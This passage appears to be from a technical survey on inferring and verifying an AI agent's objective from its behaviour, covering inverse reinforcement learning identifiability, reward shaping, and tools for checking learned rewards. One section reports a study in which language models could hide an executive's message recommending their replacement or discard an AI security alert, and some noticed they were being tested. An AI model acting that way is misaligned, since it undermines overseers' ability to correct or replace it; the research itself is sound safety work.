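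Observation cannot rule out the negative pair even if the critics are right about the conjecture. Suppose the two minus signs add three bits to the pair's description. A standard simplicity rule halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so the sensible pair starts 2³ = 8 times as probable as its negative. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere, the odds stay at 8 to 1 however long the observer watches.

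Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the inference is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, because they are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that an agent usually does better than chance at getting what it wants rules out the minimiser.

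For a learned agent, training gives this assumption some support. But training selects for behaviour that scores well on the training reward, and the agent in the red-door maze would have scored just as well with a different goal. The assumption therefore helps determine the objective's sign but does not determine its content.

The problem affects verification less than it affects learning what people want, but it limits what a verifier can conclude from a reward alone. Both readings of the agent in the three rooms predict the same walk to C, so a verifier who checks the reward and planner together will predict its behaviour correctly. But a verifier who looks only at −R will conclude that the agent avoids C. If developers keep the agent's reward and give it a better planner, it will reach C at least as reliably if the reward is R, but stay away if the reward is −R.

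### A joint fit of preferences and mistakes

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) attempted the separation in practice. Three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In one game, each player decides how many of ten tokens to put into a shared fund, where each token returns less than one token to the giver but benefits the pair.

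Their model describes a player with nine numbers. Four are preference weights, which describe how much the player cares about money, how much of that concern goes to the partner's money, how it feels about inequality, and how much it values an environmental outcome. The other five describe how it turns preferences into choices: how consistently it picks the better action (the β of Boltzmann choice), how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. The researchers estimated all nine together, so that a small contribution to the fund could count as evidence of selfishness, short-sightedness or both.

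They also instructed the language models to adopt particular preferences so that they could compare the estimates with the intended values. Across the three games, the correlation between intended and estimated weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that assumed the intended preferences and fitted only the mistakes. It also did better on likelihood and accuracy than a model that fitted only the preferences and assumed nearly perfect planning. A model fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a model that assumed optimal play with the intended preferences.

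These results show that allowing for mistakes improves predictions, which is what a verifier mostly needs. They do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model includes normative assumptions. It restricts β to zero or more, so the player can be careless but can never systematically prefer the worse action, and this excludes the minimiser. Its starting probabilities also favour good planning. The predictions across games used preferences and mistakes together, so their success does not show that the model separated the two correctly.

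When Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences of models instructed to care only about the environment, the environmental weight averaged 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. Either the models' preferences changed with the game or the method attributed some other influence to preference. Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preference and other influences.

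### Looking inside a language model

Inspecting a trained agent's internals provides evidence that observing its behaviour cannot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked goal square one move at a time.

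The model's behaviour fitted the goal well. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids, which were 7 by 7, and 79 per cent were optimal in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model did not rely on habits tied to particular layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

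The model also went for keys it did not need. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games. "Reach the goal" therefore described its behaviour well but missed a systematic tendency to move towards keys.

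The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks that read information from the activity inside a larger one. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the grid's cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A move that looks wrong on the true map may be right on the map represented in the model's activity, in which case the mistake lies in the model's information and not in its goal. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were optimal on the map the probe decoded.

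With only four possible moves, some of the matches counted in that figure will have occurred by chance. Over all moves, the decoded map explained the model's choices slightly less well than the true map did, at 82.5 per cent against about 87, perhaps because the probe could give only a single square where the model's own information was imprecise. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once and at particular places in the text. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore found information about the goal but did not show that the model used it there to choose its moves.

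The experiment also leaves open whether the model has any objective of its own, because the prompt told it where to go. The results are evidence that a language model can take on a goal it is given, keep track of where that goal is and act accordingly.

### Strategic and non-strategic influences on behaviour

Verifiers are more concerned about goals that nobody assigned. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of such goals in 23 language models. They built 11 test environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant screening a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI.

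The researchers then varied 12 features of each situation. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal:

- whether the instructions gave the model a goal;
- whether that goal conflicted with people's goals;
- whether the model faced replacement or restriction;
- whether people would review its actions;
- whether the bad action would achieve anything;
- whether its reasoning was private.

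The other six were not. They included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misconduct. The researchers set these features at random, collected 628,653 samples and fitted a statistical model of how each feature changed the odds of bad behaviour.

To compare the two groups, they measured how much the strategic features improved the fit on their own (A), how much the non-strategic ones did (B), and how much all 12 did together (C). The share of the explanation due to strategic features is then

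share = (A − B + C) / 2C

If the two groups contribute independently, so that C = A + B, this reduces to A/C. The share was slightly above one half, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it lay between 30 and 70 per cent. It did not clearly rise or fall with the models' capability.

A share of one half is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on which features they chose and how strongly they varied them. An obedient model with no goals of its own would respond both to an instruction not to misbehave, which counts as a non-strategic feature, and to an instruction to pursue a goal, which counts as a strategic one. The result does show that, for these models in these tests, strategy matters but isn't the only thing that does.

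The individual features are more informative. Where giving the model a goal or creating a conflict had a large effect, it increased bad behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. But some of this behaviour may have been harmless. In one environment, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the purchase involved a conflict of goals, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of writing the email. This counted as bad behaviour, though a cautious assistant might do the same. The researchers also adjusted the environments until bad behaviour appeared, since their first versions usually produced none. Some models remarked that they were being tested.

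The feature most relevant to whether a model has an objective is whether the bad action would work. An agent that hides a message to avoid replacement has no reason to hide it if the replacement will go ahead anyway. This feature had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent elements of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But they did not measure what the models believed about those consequences. The clues about whether an action would work also tended to be subtler than the goal conflicts and threats, which were spelled out over several paragraphs, so the models may have missed those clues.

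## How much behaviour reveals about the reward

The second premise is that an agent's behaviour reveals its objective. To test it separately, suppose the agent does have a reward function and chooses its actions by it. Suppose also the observer has unlimited data, and so knows the probability of every action in every state. Even then, several reward functions usually explain the behaviour equally well. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*.

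Whether ambiguity about the reward matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to check. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also serve the intended use equally well.

For example, suppose an agent always walks straight from room A through B to C, and its reward for entering C is either 1 or 2. An optimal agent takes the same walk in both cases, so the two rewards share a data group. An engineer who wants a robot that walks to C can use either reward, but someone who wants to know how much the agent would give up to reach C needs to know which one is correct.

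If two rewards give every action the same value, they lead to the same policy and the same recordings of behaviour, so no algorithm can use those recordings to tell the rewards apart.

### Scaling, potential shaping and redistribution

Most of the ambiguity comes from three kinds of change to a reward function. The simplest is *scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like converting pounds to pence. Every return is multiplied by that number too, so the best policy stays the best.

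*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with 0 for any state that ends the run. The reward for going from s to s′ then becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of each state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The total discounted reward of every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of those runs by total discounted reward stays the same.

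In the three rooms, let Φ(B) = 5 and let the other potentials be 0. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay or go back in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| stay in B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |

The direct route now returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. An agent that enters B and waits there for ever gains 4.5 and then loses 0.5 at every step. The discounted losses add up to 4.5, so its return is 0, also as before.

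Shaping lowers every action value in B by 5, to −4.00 for forward, −4.10 for stay and −4.19 for back. Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between these values, so the probability of each action stays the same. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards from behaviour in these rooms, however long they watch.

A verifier who inferred the shaped reward would conclude from it that the agent likes B and dislikes C. If the safety rule forbade seeking out C, the verifier would approve an agent that heads for C from every room. The potential of B could also be any other number, and the reward for entering C would then be 1 − Φ(B), so a single value in an inferred reward means little by itself.

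*Redistribution over successor states* applies when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose the floor in B is slippery, so going forward reaches C half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. The original reward gives 1 for reaching C and 0 for slipping, an average of 0.5. A reward of −1 for reaching C and 2 for slipping has the same average, so an agent that maximises expected return will make the same choices under both, though the second looks like the reward of an agent that enjoys slipping and wants to avoid C.

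Redistribution also allows an impossible step, such as a jump from A straight to C, to have any reward. The arbitrary reward does no harm until the building changes and the jump becomes possible, which is one reason an inferred reward can fail under new dynamics.

### What optimal and noisy agents leave open

An agent that always chooses optimally reveals the least about its reward, because each choice shows only that no other action was better. Even if the observer knew that the reward for going forward was 0 in A and 1 in B, the walk to C would fit any reward below 0.09 for staying in A, below 0.10 for staying in B and below 0.19 for going back from B, however negative.

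This description of the ambiguity assumes that the agent takes each of its equally good actions at least some of the time. If it always takes the same one, the observer can't tell whether the other actions are worse or equally good. An optimal agent may also never visit some states. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough to make the agent go there.

A Boltzmann agent reveals more because its mistakes are informative. In room B it goes forward with probability 0.50 and stays with probability 0.30. An observer who knows that β = 5 can calculate that staying is worse by ln(0.50/0.30)/5, or about 0.10. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann behaviour and the behaviour of an agent maximising causal entropy both leave only shaping and redistribution open. If the observer doesn't know β, scaling remains open too, since a reward of 10 for entering C with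 β = 5 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 with β = 50.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain by counting how much of the reward remains undetermined when the agent's policy is known. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the reward has 400 numbers, and a complete record of the agent's behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers.

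They also prove that, for an agent maximising causal entropy, the observer can pick any value for each state and find exactly one reward that matches both these values and the behaviour. If the observer sets every value to 0, the reward for each action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability, and an agent with this reward can choose each step by its immediate reward alone. An observer who sees behaviour in only one environment therefore cannot distinguish an agent that plans a route to C from one that happens to like each step along the way.

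Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from a series of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to 2002 work by economists and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to more general sets, including continuous quantities such as speed.

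Other kinds of data leave different ambiguities about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short clips of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise in the answers, enough comparisons determine the reward for every step that can happen. A clip can be as short as one step, so comparing "B to C" with an empty clip would reveal whether the reward for entering C is 1 or −4. Comparing only complete runs that start in A would not, because shaping with Φ(B) = 5 leaves all their returns unchanged. Noise helps here too, because the frequency of errors reveals how much better one clip is than another, whereas error-free answers reveal only which is better.

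### Uses that tolerate the ambiguity

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. An observer of a Boltzmann agent can therefore recover this ranking. The ranking is enough to train another agent in the same environment, even if training doesn't reach the best policy.

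A verifier can also rely on the inferred reward to compare complete runs from the same start, but not on the rewards it assigns to individual steps. Under both rewards for the three rooms, for example, the direct route from A is better than never reaching C by 0.9.

However, these safe uses add little to what the verifier already knows. If the environment stays the same, all the candidate rewards predict the behaviour the observer has already seen. The verifier wanted the reward in order to read it or apply it elsewhere, and the result of either use depends on which candidate is chosen.

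### Errors in the behavioural model

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into actions. Skalse and Abate also ask what happens when the observer is wrong about this. They consider an algorithm built on one behavioural model while the agent follows another. Given unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were correct. They then ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

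Boltzmann choice is the assumption most robust to error about how the agent chooses. Even when it is wrong, the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the agent gives every action some probability and its best actions the highest probability. Suppose the agent in room B goes forward 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stays or goes back with equal probability. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will wrongly conclude that staying and going back are equally bad, but will still see that going forward is best.

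If the whole ranking has to be correct, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β, and the causal entropy model only about how much weight the agent gives to being unpredictable. If the model assumes optimal choice, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong.

The condition for Boltzmann choice fails when an agent's most frequent action is not its best one. The language model that collected keys it did not need may be an example. Wherever it moved towards a key more often than towards the goal, an observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would infer that keys are valuable to it.

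A wrong discount rate is more dangerous, because shaping cancels out only at the discount rate in its formula. Suppose the agent has the original reward for entering C, chooses optimally and discounts at 0.85. It walks straight to C. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 finds that both the original and shaped rewards explain this walk, and may settle on the shaped one. But at the agent's real discount rate, the shaped reward gives a discounted total of −0.5/0.15 ≈ −3.3 for waiting in B for ever and −4 for entering C, so an agent maximising it should stop in B.

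Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible for any wrong discount rate, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. The proof covers every behavioural model that cannot detect shaping, including all three standard ones. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely establish which rate an agent used.

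Whether a small error in the discount rate changes the prediction depends on which candidate reward the observer picks. With Φ(B) = 5, the prediction changes when the true rate falls below 0.875. With Φ(B) = 50, a true rate of 0.897 is enough to change it. Behaviour does not limit how large the potential can be, so the observer needs some other reason to exclude large values.

Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem, because redistribution preserves an average that depends on the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose the observer believes that the agent slips half the time in B, when it slips one time in ten. The reward of −1 for C and 2 for slipping then looks equivalent to the original reward to the observer, but going forward earns −0.7 on average under it, so an agent with that reward would never go forward.

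Some agents may not discount future rewards at a constant rate, and people seem not to. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that for any reward such an agent might have, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. Even an observer who knows the agent's discount curve therefore can't safely use the inferred reward to train an agent that discounts exponentially.

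Skalse and Abate report that experiments in *Human irrationality* found large errors in inferred rewards when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth. They also cite work showing that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. Researchers can learn the behavioural model from data instead of assuming one, but an attempt to do this in a separate step met serious practical difficulties.

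### Several environments or discount rates

Observing the agent in other environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, for example when they differ only in their units. They regard this source as superficial. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has tried but not in every environment, so a well-chosen experiment can distinguish them.

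Their example is an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find y, a square on the way, rewarding. The experimenter can move the walls so that the agent has to choose between the two squares. In one layout, it goes to y when that takes at most 4 steps and x takes at least 11, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

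An experimenter who could set the dynamics freely would need very few environments. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. The experimenter first arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent choose one from each pair, halving the number of candidates each round until only the best state is left. A similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, and learns from them how good that state is. One environment can test all the states at once, so about 21 environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

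Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only move walls. In a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. Their algorithm searched for the maze that would rule out the most candidate rewards even if the agent responded in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 on average. With randomly chosen mazes it was 0.97 at best, and the lowest error from any single maze was above 5.

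Cao and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour in two environments can determine its reward, except for a constant added to every step, if the agent maximises causal entropy. The reward must be the same in both environments, and the dynamics or the discount rate must differ sufficiently. In the three-room example, a second discount rate distinguishes the original reward from the shaped one. At 0.9, optimal agents with either reward go to C. At 0.85, the agent with the original reward still goes to C, but the one with the shaped reward stops in B.

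But the two settings must differ substantially, because when they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two settings are enough, and notes that adding more settings can never remove the final constant. Full identification may not always be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward can transfer to a new environment without it, provided the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

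Varying the environment is the most promising remedy for a verifier, who can test a trained agent in as many environments as the budget allows. But these results all assume that the agent replans well in each new environment. An agent that follows old habits will push against a wall where there used to be a gap, and an observer who takes this for optimal behaviour may infer that the agent is rewarded for it. Retraining the agent for each environment would restore good behaviour but might also change its objective. Changing the discount rate is harder, since a trained network usually has no setting for it.

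The theorem of Cao and colleagues allows for the case where no reward fits the behaviour in both settings. An observer who finds this learns that either the behavioural model is wrong or the agent does not pursue one stable reward. In either case, a verifier should not rely on the inferred objective.

### Limits on the form of the reward

Another remedy is to assume something about the reward in advance. Suppose the observer of the three rooms knows that the reward for each step depends only on the room the agent ends up in. The shaped reward gives 4.5 for moving from A to B but −0.5 for staying in B, so the observer can rule it out.

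Some ambiguity still remains. If A and B both have a potential of 5, every step that ends in A or B has a reward of −0.5, and entering C has a reward of −4. This new reward depends only on the room entered and produces the same behaviour as the original. The agent now goes to C because staying out of it for ever would be worth −5. Both rewards make C better than staying out by the same amount, but unless the observer knows the reward for at least one step, they can't tell whether C is good or just less bad than staying out.

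Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a reward that depends only on the state can be identified up to a constant. A knight on a chessboard shows how this can fail. Every move takes it from a white square to a black one or the reverse. An observer could add a bonus to the reward for every white square and subtract a slightly larger amount for every black one, and the two would cancel along every path, so watching the knight can never reveal whether it prefers white squares. If it could also stay where it was, its choices would reveal this preference.

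A deadline can help too. Cao and colleagues prove that the agent's changing behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the run ends at a known point with a known final reward, and the environment gives the agent enough different routes through its states. Near the deadline the agent has little future left to plan for, so its choices reflect immediate rewards more directly. For example, suppose an agent is in A with one step left and nothing to gain afterwards. Under the original reward it has no reason to prefer any move, but under the shaped reward it would go forward to collect 4.5.

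Other methods select one of the candidates. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards that are sparse, meaning they have few non-zero entries, or that have a simple overall structure. In the three rooms, a preference for sparsity would select the original reward, which has only one non-zero entry. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a *normalisation*, a condition that only one of the equivalent rewards satisfies. This is convenient for statistics, but the condition is a convention and gives no evidence about which reward the agent has. Sparsity is evidence for a candidate only if there is reason to think that trained agents' objectives are sparse.

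### Keeping every candidate

An observer can also use Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one. Suppose the observer of the three rooms initially gives the original reward a probability of 60 per cent, the shaped reward 10 per cent and indifference 30 per cent. The agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, and the observer sees it walk directly to C ten times. The probability of indifference drops to well below 1 per cent, while that of the original reward rises to about 86 per cent and that of the shaped reward to about 14 per cent.

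These two rewards are still at their starting odds of six to one because they give every walk the same probability. The distribution shows how uncertain the observer still is, which a single inferred reward would not show, but the odds between equivalent rewards come entirely from the starting assumptions. For a verifier, a result such as "14 per cent likely to dislike C" is only as reliable as those assumptions.

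Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method that needs no starting probabilities. They keep the set of all rewards that fit the data and define a loss, which measures how bad an answer would be if a particular reward were the true one. They choose the answer whose worst loss over the set is smallest. The user can judge from the size of that loss whether the data are good enough for the question.

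They illustrate this with a simulated driver, Alice, who meets balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road and values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Without knowing these values, the method has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that remain possible give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method reports the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. Picking one of the possible rewards arbitrarily, as most existing methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64.

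The evidence here doesn't even settle which way Alice prefers to steer, as the error figure shows. In the three rooms, the same approach would separate what can be inferred from behaviour from what can't. If the observer knows β, the direct route from A is better than never reaching C by 0.9 under every reward that fits a Boltzmann agent, so the worst error for that comparison is 0. But the reward for entering C can differ without limit among them.

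For a verifier, this is a numerical version of approving an agent only if every reward that fits its behaviour is acceptable. It protects the verifier only if the true reward is in the set, which again depends on the behavioural model. Lazzati and Metelli can allow for imperfect agents by accepting any reward under which the observed behaviour falls short of the best return by no more than a chosen amount. Under its true reward, the Boltzmann agent in the three rooms falls short by 0.22. An allowance of 0.1 would therefore exclude that reward, while 0.3 would keep it, along with many more false ones.

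## Ways to check a reward once it has been recovered

The third premise is that an objective may be easier to check than a policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) illustrate this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which way the friend driving will turn at the next junction, but can predict that they will both end up at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference in difficulty to grow, because people's objectives will stay about as complicated as they are now while the policies of more capable agents become harder to understand.

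How to check a recovered reward depends largely on its form, which may be anything from a page of code to a neural network with millions of weights.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. It starts from the demonstrations and some runs by an agent that acts at random, then repeats four steps.

1. The language model reads some of the demonstrations and proposes a set of reward programs.
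2. Each program receives a score, which is high if the program gives large rewards to states from the demonstrations and small rewards to states from the other runs.
3. The language model mutates the better programs. It receives a program's code, some states that the program got wrong and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The 20 best programs go into the next round.
4. A new agent trains on the best program. Its runs join the random ones as examples that should earn little, so if the agent has found a way to earn reward without behaving like the expert, the next programs have to exclude it.

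Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained on the recovered program earned an average return of 2,143, compared with 2,212 for agents trained on the true reward. On Humanoid the gap was larger, 5,809 compared with 6,455, and two older methods that learn neural rewards did better than GRACE when they had 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o, the language model used in these runs, handled the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body poorly. Recovering each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

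In BabyAI, a set of maze tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball", GRACE needed only eight demonstrations per task to produce programs that perfectly distinguished new demonstrations from other runs. But some programs that fitted the demonstrations were still wrong. In a task that required opening two doors in order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another that required moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes proposed a reward for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere.

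People who know the task can find faults in a reward program by reading its code. One published program rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. It searches the user's instruction for digits and defaults to one minute if it finds none. An agent asked for "half an hour" would therefore earn the full reward for setting a one-minute timer. The program also gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. Both faults are plain in the code, but finding them takes some patience because the program is more than 200 lines long.

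### Reward trees

A decision tree is easier to read in full. It sorts each step using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an aircraft is above a certain height, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned such trees from comparisons between pairs of runs rather than from demonstrations.

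The method first estimates a return for each run from the comparisons and spreads it evenly over the run's steps. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that fall into it. The method then repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and finally removes questions that contribute little. In simulated tasks where one jet had to manoeuvre around another, trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks.

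Every step falls into exactly one leaf, so a person who has read all the leaves of a 20-leaf tree has seen the reward for every situation, including untested ones. They can also trace a leaf's reward back to the runs that produced it, which helps explain a suspicious value.

### Looking inside a neural reward

When the reward is a neural network, researchers have mostly used tools developed to study other networks. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to reproduce known rewards and examined what they had learned. One task was a small grid with a goal in either the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The network received a picture of the grid before and after each step.

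The researchers computed *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The network's output depended almost entirely on the picture after the step. An agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the researchers guessed that the network was giving a reward of 1 whenever it detected no goal. They confirmed this with pictures they made by hand. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0.

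On ordinary steps this network closely matched the true reward. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted all the goals, an agent trained on the network's reward would have headed for it. In the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step late, and the network followed the ball instead.

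Saliency maps do not show whether such a fault will affect behaviour. In a grid with goals in both corners, the first network's outputs were far from the true reward, but agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, because the outputs were still slightly higher at a goal than elsewhere. A verifier who rejected every reward that relied on something irrelevant would reject some that lead to good behaviour.

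*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) compares whole stretches of behaviour. The method takes part of a run, generates an alternative that starts in the same state, and shows the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user can guess that the reward penalises swerving. These pairs helped a second neural network, which stood in for a human user, predict the rewards of new runs, though not perfectly. How much people would learn from the same pairs is an open question.

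### Simplifying a reward before viewing it

Some of the clutter in a learned reward may be harmless potential shaping. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) try to remove it before anyone looks at the reward. They search for the potential that makes the reward simplest by some measure, such as the average size of the rewards or how much they change from one step to the next.

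When Jenner and Gleave wrote a reward by hand for a 10-by-10 grid and then obscured it with shaping, the method produced a simplified version close to the original, with the goal clearly visible. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained noisy and hard to read after simplification. Because the method had removed shaping from the handwritten rewards, they concluded that the learned rewards contained real errors as well as shaping.

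A simple-looking version can also hide the goal. In the three rooms, the shaped reward with a potential of 5 in B has entries whose sizes add up to 14, while the original reward has a total of 1. But potentials of 0.9 in A and 1 in B bring the total down to 0.47:

| Step | Original reward | Smallest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay or go back in A | 0 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| stay in B | 0 | −0.10 |
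| B back to A | 0 | −0.19 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 |

This version gives 0 for the best action in each room and a small penalty for any other. It does little more than restate the policy, and it does not mark C as the goal. Counting non-zero entries would favour the original reward, but Jenner and Gleave used the size of the entries because their search method cannot minimise a count directly.

### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

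A verifier who already has a trusted reward can measure how far the recovered one is from it. Simply subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because shaping and scaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* in 2020, removes both effects. It first standardises each reward:

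standardised reward = reward for the step + γ × (average reward for leaving the new state) − (average reward for leaving the old state) − γ × (average reward overall)

In the three-room example, shaping raises the reward for entering B by 4.5 and lowers the reward for every step out of B by 5. The second term therefore falls by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the rise. The remaining terms cancel the other effects of shaping.

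The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its correlation with another reward, so scale does not affect the distance between them. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for a reward and its negative.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in an agent's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards for a grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards lead to the same path, so watching an agent would not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards favours a path further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

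In another experiment, a simulated object had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards had distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did badly.

The EPIC distance depends on which steps are in the sample. To show this, the researchers built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Random and expert agents rarely or never went there, so the distance was below 0.02 on their steps, but it was 0.40 on steps from a mixture of the two kinds of behaviour. If the sample leaves out the steps that matter, a low EPIC distance is therefore no safer to rely on than a passed behavioural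 test.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits an agent's regret, even in environments with different dynamics:

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how poorly the sample covers the steps that optimal agents take. If the sample gives equal weight to every imaginable step in a grid of 100 squares with four moves, K can be as large as 100² × 4 = 40,000. With γ = 0.9, the limit on regret is then 6.4 million times the distance multiplied by the size of the rewards. The theorem shows that regret approaches 0 as the distance does, but the limit is too loose to be useful at the distances in these experiments.

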